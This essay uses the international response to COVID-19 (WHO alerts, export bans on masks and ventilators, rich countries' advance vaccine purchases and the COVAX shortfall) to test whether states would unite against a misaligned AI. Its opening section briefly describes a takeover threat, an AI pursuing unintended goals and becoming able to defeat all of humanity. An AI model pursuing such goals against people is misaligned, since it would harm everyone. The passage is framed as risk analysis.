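# The International Response to COVID-19 as a Test of Unity Against a Shared Threat

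## The shared-threat argument and the course of the pandemic

The common-enemy hypothesis is the claim that a shared danger makes rival groups set aside their quarrels and cooperate. The COVID-19 pandemic is its largest recent test. A new virus spread across the world within months, and governments already at odds had to decide how far to work together. Their conduct interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because some hopes of surviving an AI disaster depend on countries joining forces against it.

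Ronald Reagan, then president of the United States, gave a well-known statement of the idea to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. He said that perhaps people needed "some outside, universal threat" to make them recognise their common bond, and that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. He then asked whether an alien force was not already present, and named it as war, using the aliens as a figure of speech in a plea for peace. The full text (Reagan Library, 1987) also shows how serious those differences still were. Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan and accused Nicaragua's government of betraying its own revolution, though he also reported an agreement in principle with Moscow to eliminate an entire class of nuclear weapons.

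Social scientists had the idea long before Reagan. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, trace it to the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside." Economists now speak of a common-enemy effect, and De Jaegher (2021), in *Common‐Enemy Effects*, a review of the relevant game theory, counts nature as a possible enemy alongside a person or a group. Sumner, though, was describing peace within one group that is fighting another. Reagan extended the idea to all of humanity, rivals included, and evidence about a single group does not necessarily apply at that scale.

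Weisel and Zultan argue that an outside threat raises cooperation only when people see it as a threat to the group as a whole, and that people who feel personally in danger look after themselves. Their experiments involved individuals in a laboratory. If governments behave in a similar way, international cooperation depends heavily on whether ministers see a new disease as a danger to the world or to the voters at home.

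### The argument from COVID-19

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The most serious worry is that such systems could become capable enough to defeat all of humanity combined. Nearly everyone would lose if that happened and so would have a reason to resist, which makes the common-enemy hypothesis attractive here. How much time people would have to organise depends on the speed of takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Takeoff would last years if it were slow and days to months if it were fast.

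In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, the philosopher Brian Wong (2026) grants that the two countries compete hard over AI, but argues that they have a common interest because misaligned systems could threaten the existence of both. He proposes joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users of AI and wider academic exchange. In *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, Brit, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, suggests that a misaligned AI is the alien threat Reagan imagined, but finds the thought that humanity would unite against it a little too comforting. Brit fears that strong countries would cooperate at the expense of weak ones, each power overlooking what the others do in places such as Tibet or Ukraine.

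Both writers are discussing an event that has not happened. COVID-19 has, and an argument from it runs as follows:

1. COVID-19 endangered every country, and governments recognised the danger.
2. Rival states mostly did not unite against it.
3. The causes of that failure would also be present in an AI crisis.
4. So nobody should take it for granted that states would unite against a misaligned AI.

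States might still unite. The conclusion is only that anyone who expects them to should give a reason beyond the size of the danger.

Governments recognised the threat. In May 2020 more than 130 countries co-sponsored a resolution on the pandemic at the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, which adopted it by consensus. Whether they all faced the *same* threat is less clear. In *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the political scientist Jennifer Welsh observes that rich countries could take steps to protect themselves whatever happened in poor ones, and that not every government believed the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe", either as epidemiology or as politics. A defender of the common-enemy hypothesis can fairly reply that the pandemic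 was never a full test, because some countries could use their wealth to partly protect themselves, which they could not do against an AI able to defeat everyone.

Welsh is blunt about the failure to unite, describing governments as having "retreated inward". They competed for medical supplies and raced one another for vaccines, while rivalry between the United States and China undermined joint action. The UN Security Council took months to pass a resolution on the disease. But scientists working across borders with private companies developed vaccines with what Welsh calls spectacular success, and governments came to share treatment results and synchronise their spending against the economic slump. These are substantial exceptions to the argument that governments mostly failed to unite.

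The argument depends most on its claim about causes. The explanations Welsh collects include great-power rivalry, weakly designed institutions, reluctance to share information promptly, populist distrust of experts and nationalist pressure to look inward. None of these is specific to viruses, but a virus has no strategy, and that may matter. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, modelled a group defending itself first against nature and then against a thinking opponent. Against nature, every contribution helps a little, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Cooperation can hold against a thinking opponent because the defence is only as good as its weakest part, so a member who slacks undoes everyone's effort, including his own. If an AI crisis resembled the second situation, the pandemic would be too pessimistic a guide to it. However,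 this result comes from a simple model, and writers on AI safety disagree about how closely a pandemic resembles an AI crisis.

*Coronavirus as a test run for x risks*, a LessWrong post, offers a more hopeful reading of the same months. The "x risks" in its title are existential risks, those that could end humanity or ruin its future. The post lists predictions, some by forum members and some by government scientists, that governments would not impose strong measures, that people would not comply with them, or that the measures would achieve little. By the time of writing, things had gone better than predicted. The post attributes this to a "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, mock Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". It argues that most governments and individuals have a stronger short-term aversion to danger than many observers suspected, though this aversion fades once the threat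 is no longer imminent.

The scale of the early measures supports the shared-threat argument. By 1 April 2020, about 93 percent of the world's people lived in countries with travel restrictions, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited in *Recognizing the problem*, an account of the first reactions to the virus. The speed of the response is weaker evidence. The EU Institute for Security Studies noted in its brief *Who's first wins* that several governments took days to impose emergency measures even after the rate of spread and the fatality rate had become clear, a significant delay when infections are multiplying.

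The hopeful reading and the argument from COVID-19 can both be true, since a government can act forcefully but alone, as when it closes its border. They differ on what an AI crisis would require. A strong instinct for self-preservation might be enough if each country could contain the danger on its own territory. But if a system built in one country could harm all the others, separate efforts would leave every country exposed whenever one government held back.

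### From Wuhan to the end of the emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency, which its member states govern and largely fund. On 31 December 2019, the health commission of Wuhan, a city in central China, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. *COVID-19 in 2020*, a timeline by the news outlet Devex, says Chinese authorities alerted WHO that day. According to WHO's own chronology (WHO 2020), however, its China office found the announcement on the commission's website, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for details on 1 and 2 January, and officials supplied some on 3 January. Also on 3 January, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus.

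WHO had the virus's genetic sequences from China by 11 January. On 13 January it published a partner laboratory's protocol for a test, and Thailand reported the first case outside China. On 14 January WHO passed on the preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the disease spread between people, though it told reporters the same day that limited spread was possible. According to the Lowy Institute, Chinese health officials also warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call that day.

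WHO's highest legal alert at the time was a "public health emergency of international concern", which its Director-General could declare under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states report and respond to outbreaks. A committee of 15 independent experts met on 22 and 23 January to advise on whether to declare one, but split evenly. Several members thought there was too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate level of warning. On 30 January the committee advised declaring an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so. Outside China, there were then 98 known cases and no deaths.

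Many people remember the later date of 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". In remarks that WHO (2023) published for the third anniversary, Tedros said that the January declaration was far more significant. The six weeks between the two dates are hard to explain for anyone who expects a recognised danger to produce prompt action, because WHO had already raised the formal alarm. Confirmed cases passed 100,000 by 7 March and a million by 4 April.

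Pledges of unity came quickly after that. On 26 March the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, committed to "do whatever it takes" alongside WHO. The Assembly resolution in May called for fair distribution of all essential health technologies. On 31 December 2020, a year to the day after the Wuhan announcement, WHO validated its first COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use. By the end of April 2023, countries had given more than 13.3 billion vaccine doses and confirmed about 765 million cases, according to WHO figures reported by UN News.

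Tedros declared the emergency over on 5 May 2023, 1,221 days after WHO first learned of the cluster. He warned that the virus was here to stay and said that a lack of coordination, equity and solidarity had cost lives (WHO, 2023). He was a close witness but not a detached one, since his own agency was responsible for coordinating the response. Anderson (2026) reported in *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* that the disease left the ten leading causes that same year.

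Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO for 2020 to 2023. The true toll is much higher, and researchers estimate it through excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what past trends would predict. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over the four years, with a peak of 10.4 million in 2021, when deaths worldwide were 17.9 percent above the expected level. PAHO, WHO's Americas office, published an earlier estimate for only 2020 and 2021 in *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022).

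The larger figure includes people who died from unrecorded infections, or because hospitals were overwhelmed or ordinary care stopped. It measures the severity of the pandemic rather than the harm done by disunity, because a great many of these people would have died even with the best achievable cooperation.

### What would count as unity

People who say that the world united, or failed to, often mean different things. Governments can cooperate by sharing information, sharing scarce goods, or accepting joint decisions, which require very different sacrifices. Vaccine researchers, for instance, could exchange results freely in the same year that their governments were outbidding one another for supplies.

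Sharing information seems to demand the least sacrifice, since a country that passes on a genetic sequence still has it. But disclosure can lead to trade and travel restrictions, blame, and trouble at home. Welsh notes that governments worried about security or social order therefore have a reason to withhold information. A state passes the test if it shares what it knows early enough for others to act on it and lets outsiders check it. It fails if it conceals the danger, delays until the warning is useless, or punishes the people who raise the alarm. In January 2020, China partly passed and partly failed. WHO received the sequences within two weeks of the Wuhan announcement, but officials were privately giving one another a graver warning than the one the public heard.

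Sharing scarce goods is harder, because a mask or a dose sent abroad cannot be used at home. Governments cannot reasonably be expected to treat foreigners exactly like their own citizens, and almost none would pass that test. A fairer standard is based on risk. A country passes if, once it has covered its own most vulnerable people, it lets supplies go to nurses and old people elsewhere before it protects healthy young adults at home. It fails if supplies go to whoever can pay for them or already holds them while people in greater danger abroad go without. The main evidence is the bans on exporting medical supplies and the shortfall of COVAX, the pooled scheme for buying and sharing vaccines.

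A government accepts joint decisions when it follows a common rule or body even though it would have chosen otherwise on its own. Welsh sets a similar bar for political cooperation, which she defines as requiring structured and repeated dealings, harmonised policies and reciprocal commitments towards a common goal. Attending a summit or voting for a non-binding resolution does not meet that bar. The G20 statement and the Assembly's consensus are therefore weak evidence of unity, since governments could support both and still decide everything for themselves. Stronger evidence would be a government keeping its border open, or giving up a contract, because an agreed rule required it. Governments seldom faced that choice under the International Health Regulations in 2020, because the Regulations allowed them to go beyond WHO's recommendations on trade and travel, and to set some obligations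 aside on grounds of necessity.

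## Export bans on masks, ventilators and medicines

Protective equipment was the first scarce good in the pandemic that governments had to either share or keep. Many kept it by restricting exports through bans, quotas or licence requirements. The economist Simon Evenett, whose Global Trade Alert team at the University of St. Gallen monitors trade barriers, wrote on the policy site VoxEU that 24 countries had curbed exports of medical supplies by 10 March 2020. He reported in *Tackling COVID-19 Together* (2020) that the total had reached 54 governments by 21 March.

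The World Trade Organization (WTO) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic by 23 April 2020, in its note *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Its total was nearly 90 by the end of July, according to Casey and Cimino-Isaacs (2020) in *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a briefing for the US Congress.

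These totals are not directly comparable. Global Trade Alert's March figure covers medical goods, while the WTO's also includes countries that restricted food or toilet paper. The WTO's total of 80 counts each European Union member separately, and would be 54 if the EU counted as one. Global Trade Alert searches government websites and news reports in several languages, and a second analyst checks each find. The WTO secretariat drew on news reports for its April total, but its regular database contains only measures that the government concerned has verified. *Trade Policy Responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 9 October Global Trade Alert had recorded 645 changes to trade in food and medical goods, including cuts in import barriers, while the WTO database had 243.

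Governments were slow to tell one another about their export restrictions. WTO members must report new restrictions as soon as possible, and within six months. By 23 April only 13 had reported any, or 39 with the EU's members counted separately. Most of the others were not yet in breach because the six months had not run out, but hospitals looking for suppliers in April needed the information then. Reporting had also been poor in the past. Between 2007 and 2012, governments introduced 251 restrictions on food exports but sent the WTO's agriculture committee only eight notifications.

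### What the rules allow and what a ban does

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's basic treaty on goods, generally forbids export bans and quotas, but it exempts temporary measures "to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of essential products. A separate clause permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, so long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. The political scientist Pelc (2020), in *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?*, judges that practically all the pandemic restrictions would qualify. He adds that governments have avoided stricter rules for seventy years because they expect to need the freedom in a crisis. On that reading, most governments that banned exports stayed within their trade commitments, which were limited.

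The WTO note explains how an export ban causes harm. If a country that makes a large share of the world's masks stops exporting them, its manufacturers can sell only at home, so local buyers find more masks at a lower price. Elsewhere, masks become scarcer and more expensive, and countries with no mask factories pay the higher price or go without. Other exporting countries then see foreign buyers bidding for their stocks and feel pressure to impose bans as well, which raises the world price again.

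An export ban can also hurt the country that imposes it. Manufacturers have less reason to expand when the home price is low and they can't sell abroad, while smugglers have more reason to take masks out of the country. If a trading partner retaliates by withholding filters or fabric, production may stop. Game theory addresses whether a ban can still be a government's best move, given what other governments are doing.

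Export bans on ventilators can cut off regions with few or no major exporters of their own. Evenett found that only 25 countries exported more than $10 million worth of ventilators in 2018. One was in Latin America, and none was in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. Ventilator makers often buy parts from several countries, so export curbs on components can slow production even when a government doesn't restrict finished machines.

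Evenett and colleagues estimated that the bans raised prices by about 22 percent for face masks and 3.3 percent for medical products overall. They divided the share of world exports that the bans covered by an estimate of how strongly imports respond to price. This simple model probably understates the increases because it leaves out licence requirements and quotas. Bown (2022) reports in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* that the price of the masks and respirators that China exported was more than 700 percent higher in April 2020 than before the pandemic. That rise is so much larger than the estimated effect of the bans that the surge in demand must explain most of it, and there would have been a severe shortage even if every government had kept its border open.

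### Europe, the United States and China

France requisitioned protective equipment for its health workers on 3 March, and Germany banned exports the next day. Both measures applied to shipments within the EU, including those to Italy, which needed equipment most urgently and went into lockdown on 9 March. German authorities stopped 240,000 masks bound for a Swiss buyer, and the Swiss government called in the German ambassador to complain. The French order prevented the manufacturer Valmy from delivering millions of masks to Britain's National Health Service.

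On 15 March 2020 the European Commission published *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402*, which required exporters to get authorisation before sending protective equipment out of the EU. The Commission hoped that this shared restriction would persuade member states to reopen trade with each other. Germany repealed its own export decree on 19 March but said it might reinstate the decree at any time, according to Global Compliance News (2020). The EU scheme ended on 25 May, according to Global Trade Alert's *EU* entry.

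In this case governments accepted a joint decision over a scarce good within two weeks, but it moved the barrier to the EU's external border. The Commission soon exempted Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, while Balkan countries had to wait longer. Evenett recounts that Serbia's president reacted furiously, asked China for supplies and began calling Xi Jinping a "friend and brother". The effect on trade is less clear. Bown notes that EU exports did not surge once the controls expired, so rising demand at home may have limited exports more than the controls did.

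In the United States, the national stockpile of protective equipment was almost empty by early April. On 3 April the manufacturer 3M disclosed that the administration had asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company warned that this would have "significant humanitarian implications". Four days later the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule requiring its approval to export certain respirators, masks and gloves. The rule initially applied to exports to Canada and Mexico, but the agency exempted both countries in a revision published on 17 April.

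The administration also instructed 3M to import 166.5 million respirators from its factories in China over three months, so it was relying on China to keep exporting while it restricted American exports. American exports of masks and respirators to Canada and Mexico were nevertheless 26 percent higher in the last three quarters of 2020 than a year earlier, though nobody knows how much higher they would have been without the rule. Canada responded in August by announcing subsidies for a 3M respirator factory in Ontario.

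China's case is the earliest and the most disputed. Casey and Cimino-Isaacs report that some analysts trace the worldwide scramble to February 2020, when the Chinese government reserved medical supplies for domestic use and backed large purchases abroad. In the first quarter of that year, the volume of China's exports fell 12.5 percent from a year earlier for masks and respirators and 22.1 percent for protective garments. News media reported that Beijing was restricting exports, which it denied.

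Customs data cannot establish why exports fell, because a factory closed by lockdown, a hospital buying up local stock and an official ban all reduce exports in the same way. Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, normally supplied more than a third of China's exports of protective garments but accounted for about three quarters of the fall. This suggests that the outbreak itself caused much of the decline, at least for garments.

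China's exports recovered by April and then rose sharply. The value of the protective goods that Bown tracked increased from $22.9 billion in 2019 to $88.1 billion in 2020. Higher prices account for part of this, but from April to December the volume of masks and respirators was 130 percent above the previous year's. Casey and Cimino-Isaacs wrote that China seemed to be choosing destinations for political reasons. Bown found that shipments to the United States, China's main rival, broadly followed the same pattern as those to Europe and the rest of the world. His totals weigh against the idea that China deprived its rival of supplies, though they could easily hide favours to smaller countries.

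### Who restricted exports, and why

Trade records show what a government did and sometimes what followed, but not whether ministers acted from panic, concern for their nurses or a wish for leverage over a rival. The records also omit some curbs, such as a minister's private threat to a manufacturer who sells abroad. Researchers have instead looked for what distinguishes the countries that imposed restrictions from the many that did not.

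Countries that took longer to complete public purchases imposed more export curbs, according to Hoekman, Shingal and colleagues (2020) in *COVID-19, Public Procurement Regimes and Trade Policy*. A purchase normally took an average of 717 days, ranging from 270 in South Korea to 2,062 in Venezuela. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for population, the quality of government and the number of COVID-19 cases. A plausible reason is that officials who cannot buy masks quickly can still stop them from leaving the country. The researchers call their results "no more than suggestive", and some other difference between the countries could explain the correlation. If the link is causal, some bans came from administrative weakness, and faster purchasing might have prevented them without any change in how governments felt about one another.

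Hoekman, Santi and Shingal (2024), in *Country characteristics and trade policy during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied the first eighteen months and found that countries that imported more medical goods than they exported were more likely to restrict exports. Rich countries did so more often than poorer ones and kept their curbs for longer than middle-income countries. Countries in many trade agreements also imposed more export curbs, which counts against the expectation that existing ties restrain governments in a crisis.

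Retaliation against export curbs appears to have been uncommon, although many economists had hoped that fear of it would restrain governments. Pelc examined 10,261 records from January to May 2020, each describing one country's restriction on selling one product to one partner, and found that the heaviest users of export curbs did not face more curbs from the countries they targeted. India restricted exports more than any other country, but its partners depended on its medicines and were in no position to retaliate. The countries that others targeted most were those with the greatest need for imports, above all the United States.

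Pelc concludes that the fear of retaliation did not deter the largest producers, though he thinks it does restrain import-dependent countries such as Canada. His data are a single snapshot, so they cannot show which countries imposed restrictions first. They also include only countries that restricted something, so they omit any government that imposed no restrictions because it feared retaliation. Pressure sometimes worked, as when India lifted its ban on exporting the drug hydroxychloroquine to the United States after negotiations with the White House.

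### A government's duty to its own hospitals

A health minister arguably fails at the job by letting masks leave the country while local nurses work without them. The WTO itself called the restrictions "understandable". Supporters of the American rule argued that without it, traders could escape domestic laws against hoarding by selling abroad at higher prices, and that FEMA could still release any surplus. In *COVID-19 Trade Myth Debunks*, the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed warnings that the rule would provoke retaliation, arguing that most countries were already screening exports for their own needs.

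Some economic research also supports export controls. Hoekman and colleagues (2024) describe a model in which a country gains most by taxing exports of essential goods, subsidising imports and helping its producers expand. Bown notes that European and American export prices rose far less than Chinese ones, and asks whether the controls held them down.

Critics reply that governments had better ways to protect their hospitals. Evenett proposed that they guarantee manufacturers a minimum price for a set quantity of supplies, which would encourage new production without shutting out foreign buyers. Evenett's *COVID-era Trade Policy Interventions Affecting Medical Goods* (2022) adds that some countries responded effectively early in the pandemic without restricting trade. However, a price guarantee does not provide masks that hospital staff need immediately, and even the WTO accepts that a large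 exporter's ban can increase supplies at home in the short run.

A government's duty to its own hospitals justifies a brief licensing scheme that allows the export of supplies those hospitals do not need. Germany's ban of early March 2020 is much harder to justify on those grounds, because it held back equipment from Italy when Italian health workers were in greater danger than German ones.

### How long the restrictions lasted

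On 30 March 2020, G20 trade ministers declared that emergency measures must be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary". In May, 42 WTO members pledged to lift theirs as soon as possible, but the United States, the EU and China did not join them. Many restrictions ended quickly. Hoekman and colleagues found in their procurement study that trade restrictions with a known end date lasted 58 days on average, though this average excludes those still in force.

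Other restrictions remained in place. By October 2021, the WTO had recorded 117 pandemic export restrictions, of which 45 were still in force, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports*. The WTO (2023) reported that 21 remained in mid-May 2023, days after the World Health Organization had declared the emergency over.

Governments also lowered many barriers to imports. Evenett and colleagues estimate that these reforms covered $165 billion of medical trade, compared with $135 billion for export curbs. This is weak evidence of solidarity, because cheaper imports also help a country obtain scarce goods for itself, and countries that restricted exports more tended to ease imports more.

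WTO members later confirmed the importance of "due restraint" in emergency controls on medical exports, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The ministry also describes a much more specific idea, which would limit such controls to three months in principle and require governments to justify any extension. In August 2020, when more than half of that year's medical export curbs were still in force, Casey and Cimino-Isaacs reported fears that governments would also restrict vaccine exports.

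## Vaccine purchases by rich states and the COVAX shortfall

Vaccine nationalism means securing vaccine for a country's own population first, by contract or export control, while people at higher risk abroad go without. Governments did this mainly through advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy doses of a vaccine before regulators have approved it or anyone has made it. Rich countries signed such contracts in 2020, so they already had priority for doses when several governments restricted vaccine exports in 2021.

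A company that builds a production line before trial results arrive can save months, but it may end up with a factory for a vaccine that doesn't work. Under an advance purchase contract, the buyer takes on part of that risk by promising to buy a set number of doses if the vaccine is approved, and sometimes by paying part of the price upfront. In return, the buyer gets a claim on early supplies. The United States announced a $2.1 billion deal with the drug companies Sanofi and GSK at the end of July 2020. Price, Sachs and colleagues (2020) pointed out that no regulator anywhere had approved a COVID-19 vaccine at the time.

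Nobody knew which vaccines would succeed, so governments signed with several companies to raise their chances of having at least one that worked, as DW's *Nations race to buy coronavirus vaccines* (2020) explained. Most candidates also required two doses. A cautious government could therefore order several doses per citizen without expecting to use them all.

Orders grew quickly, and wealthy countries had reserved more than a billion doses by 2 August 2020, according to Bloomberg's *When it comes to COVID shots, rich nations are first in line* (2020). Later that month, Axios' *Countries put their populations first in scramble for COVID vaccines* (2020) put American purchases at 800 million doses of six vaccines, with options on a billion more, and British purchases at 340 million doses for 67 million people. The EU, Canada and Japan had each ordered hundreds of millions, according to *COVID-19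 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries*, so these five buyers had together ordered around two billion. Worldwide, all buyers had pre-ordered 5.7 billion doses by 11 August, according to Couronne's *Pre-orders of COVID-19 vaccine top five billion* (2020).

Britain had about five doses on order for each resident, enough to vaccinate everyone twice over and, in hindsight, too many. *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* concludes that all buyers, and rich ones especially, overestimated the chance that vaccines would fail in development. A government that ordered only one vaccine would have looked reckless if it had failed, so it was reasonable for each country to spread its orders across several. But because all the rich countries did this at once, their orders took up most of the early supply.

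The share of doses reserved by high-income countries varied by manufacturer. They reserved about 67 percent of Pfizer's committed doses and 80 percent of Moderna's, according to *Which roads lead to access?*, a comparison of how different vaccines reached the market. *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options, herd immunity* gives 83 percent for Pfizer and 73 percent for Moderna. By either estimate, the two companies, whose vaccines were among the first to reach Western markets, sold mainly to high-income countries. AstraZeneca committed only 19 percent of its doses to high-income countries and about half to poorer ones, mostly India.

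### Doses per person in 2021

According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), high-income countries had given the equivalent of one dose per person by July 2021, and upper-middle-income countries had done so by August. Low-income countries were still far below that level at the end of the year. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) report in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* that the pooled scheme COVAX had by then delivered about 22 doses per 100 people in low-income countries, 79 percent of all the doses those countries had received. This implies that they had received roughly 28 doses per 100 people from all sources.

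The same arithmetic gives more than 55 doses per 100 people for the lower-middle-income countries that COVAX supported, excluding India. These countries could buy more for themselves, and COVAX supplied only 38 percent of their doses. COVAX deliveries also varied widely within the group. By December 2021 it had sent Haiti enough to give 5 percent of its people one dose, and Bangladesh enough for 75 percent.

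Only 9 percent of people in low-income countries had received a first dose by the end of 2021, and about 5 percent were fully vaccinated. Some of the gap between rich and poor countries arose after delivery, because not all the doses that arrived were administered.

### Export controls and vaccine diplomacy

Rich governments reinforced their vaccine contracts with trade controls. Cooper and colleagues report that the United States was widely perceived to have held back global supply in early 2021 by blocking exports of materials that vaccine makers elsewhere needed. They don't estimate how many fewer doses were made as a result.

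From 30 January 2021 the European Commission required companies to get authorisation before exporting COVID-19 vaccines made in the EU. In March, Italy used the scheme to stop about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia. The EU was then in dispute with AstraZeneca over late deliveries, and later took the company to court. The scheme exempted shipments to COVAX's poorer members, so it was aimed mainly at other rich buyers.

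China and Russia stayed out of COVAX at first and made their own arrangements. On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian vaccine named Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite, and claimed it gave lasting immunity. Couronne listed five vaccines in the final stage of trials, and Sputnik V was not among them. Critics described the sales and gifts that followed as vaccine diplomacy, the use of vaccine supplies to win influence abroad.

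About 60 percent of the purchase agreements for each of two vaccines, Russia's Sputnik V and the one made by the Chinese company Sinopharm, were with poorer countries, according to *Which roads lead to access?*. The two producers signed more agreements than most competitors but committed fewer doses than the Western companies. The contracts cannot show whether Beijing and Moscow wanted influence, income or goodwill, and a country with no other supplier had reason to accept whatever the motive. São Paulo's Butantan Institute agreed in June 2020 to produce the vaccine of another Chinese company, Sinovac. That deal and a similar one with AstraZeneca supplied 55 percent of Brazil's doses by the end of 2021.

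Western governments practised vaccine diplomacy too. Cooper and colleagues found that countries donating through COVAX chose which countries would receive their surplus doses for diplomatic reasons, while counting the cost as foreign aid. Vaccine diplomacy did not always hinder cooperation. COVAX signed contracts with three Chinese companies in June and July 2021. RTI International found that in Cameroon the Chinese government provided some of the vaccine, while COVAX paid for the health workers who gave it.

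### COVAX's design

COVAX began in April 2020 under WHO, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI funds vaccine development, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran COVAX's purchasing. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, formally joined them in 2021. COVAX's designers wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries bought up the vaccine and donated their surplus too late to be of much use.

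COVAX was designed for rich and poor countries to buy vaccines together. By pooling demand from more than 190 participants, it would be a large enough customer to negotiate good prices and invest in many vaccines at once. Self-financing members would pay for their own doses and have a backup if the vaccines they had ordered separately failed. Donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment.

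Under WHO's rule for sharing the doses, every country would receive enough for 20 percent of its people before any country received more. That would roughly cover health workers, old people and others at high risk. A rule based on how badly the virus was hitting each country would have matched need more closely, but it would have been harder to agree on and easier to manipulate.

COVAX had a weakness from the start because its members could still buy vaccine elsewhere. By 8 October 2020, Britain and Canada, both members, had bought more than enough vaccine for their entire populations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Will low-income countries have to wait on COVID vaccines?* (2020). *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that EU officials first advised member states against joining because they expected "higher prices and later supplies".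 The EU reversed course in September but continued to buy vaccine for its members separately. The United States did not join COVAX's joint purchasing.

Until September 2021, COVAX also allocated its doses without counting those that members had obtained elsewhere, so it sometimes sent scarce doses to places where people were in less danger. It allocated Britain 270,000 doses for the second quarter of 2021, although about 60 percent of British people had received a first dose by June. Gavi had contracts with its paying members, and some officials thought it unfair to penalise countries for finding other suppliers.

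### How COVAX fell behind

By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion to the fund for poorer countries but paid in only $400 million. Gavi could not sign binding contracts without money to back them, and its audit and finance committee initially refused to let it use its core funds. At the end of the year COVAX had two binding contracts, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute of India and 170 million from AstraZeneca.

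Gavi (2022) argues that this late start put COVAX months behind richer buyers. Cooper and colleagues are less sure. Some senior insiders told them that no finished deal had to wait for cash, though others disagreed. COVAX also had substantial funds for months before it signed its large contracts with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, three of the earliest successful producers. They doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich governments even with more money.

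Rich states bought vaccines very quickly. The United States had already secured 800 million doses when COVAX's only contract was with the Serum Institute, and it had secured at least 1.2 billion by March 2021. Everyone interviewed for *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of drug companies' dealings with COVAX, named separate purchases by governments as the main obstacle to those dealings. By the time COVAX had money and political backing, there was too little vaccine left to buy.

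Many of COVAX's own staff and partners suspected that manufacturers served richer customers first even after signing with COVAX. Pfizer agreed in January 2021 to supply 40 million doses but had delivered little more than one million by mid-May. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, against an average of $20.85 in high-income countries, so the company had a commercial reason to serve COVAX last. Cooper and colleagues found no decisive proof that any company put richer customers first, and manufacturing problems and slow negotiations over liability for side effects also caused delays. Few COVAX contracts had enforceable delivery dates. The commentary *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* argues that secrecy about contracts and delivery times harmed COVAX more than advance purchasing itself did.

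COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which had a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine. Gavi, with help from the Gates Foundation, paid it $300 million in advance, partly to build production capacity for poorer countries. The price was $3 a dose. COVAX expected the company to supply 64 percent of its doses in the first five months of 2021. Some people warned at the time that India might ban exports, and UNICEF had already had similar trouble buying protective equipment there, but no other manufacturer was offering comparable quantities.

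The first results were good. COVAX vaccines reached India in January 2021 and Ghana on 24 February, and 42 days later 100 countries had received 38 million doses. Then a second wave struck India, and its government halted vaccine exports in the spring. COVAX lost its main supplier, the Serum Institute, when demand in poor countries was strongest. By October the Serum Institute had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's own programme. India was also one of the countries COVAX was set up to help, but COVAX had committed only 180 million doses to it.

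COVAX turned to other manufacturers and to donations. Its designers had left donations out of the plan with the 2009 flu pandemic in mind, and had made few preparations for them when rich countries began asking about donating surplus doses in late 2020. Each donation needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer. Some doses arrived so close to expiry that countries refused them or had to throw them away. Gavi staff who worked with recipient countries told the evaluators that they felt pressure to get countries to accept unwanted doses, although some colleagues disputed this.

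The largest single source of help was an American arrangement with Pfizer, which promised COVAX 500 million doses in June 2021 and had raised the total to a billion by September. Donations provided about half of COVAX's supply that year. *The devil's in the detail*, a review of pandemic financing, draws on earlier research to argue that rich countries donated only after meeting their own needs, and so did little to reduce inequality in when people were vaccinated.

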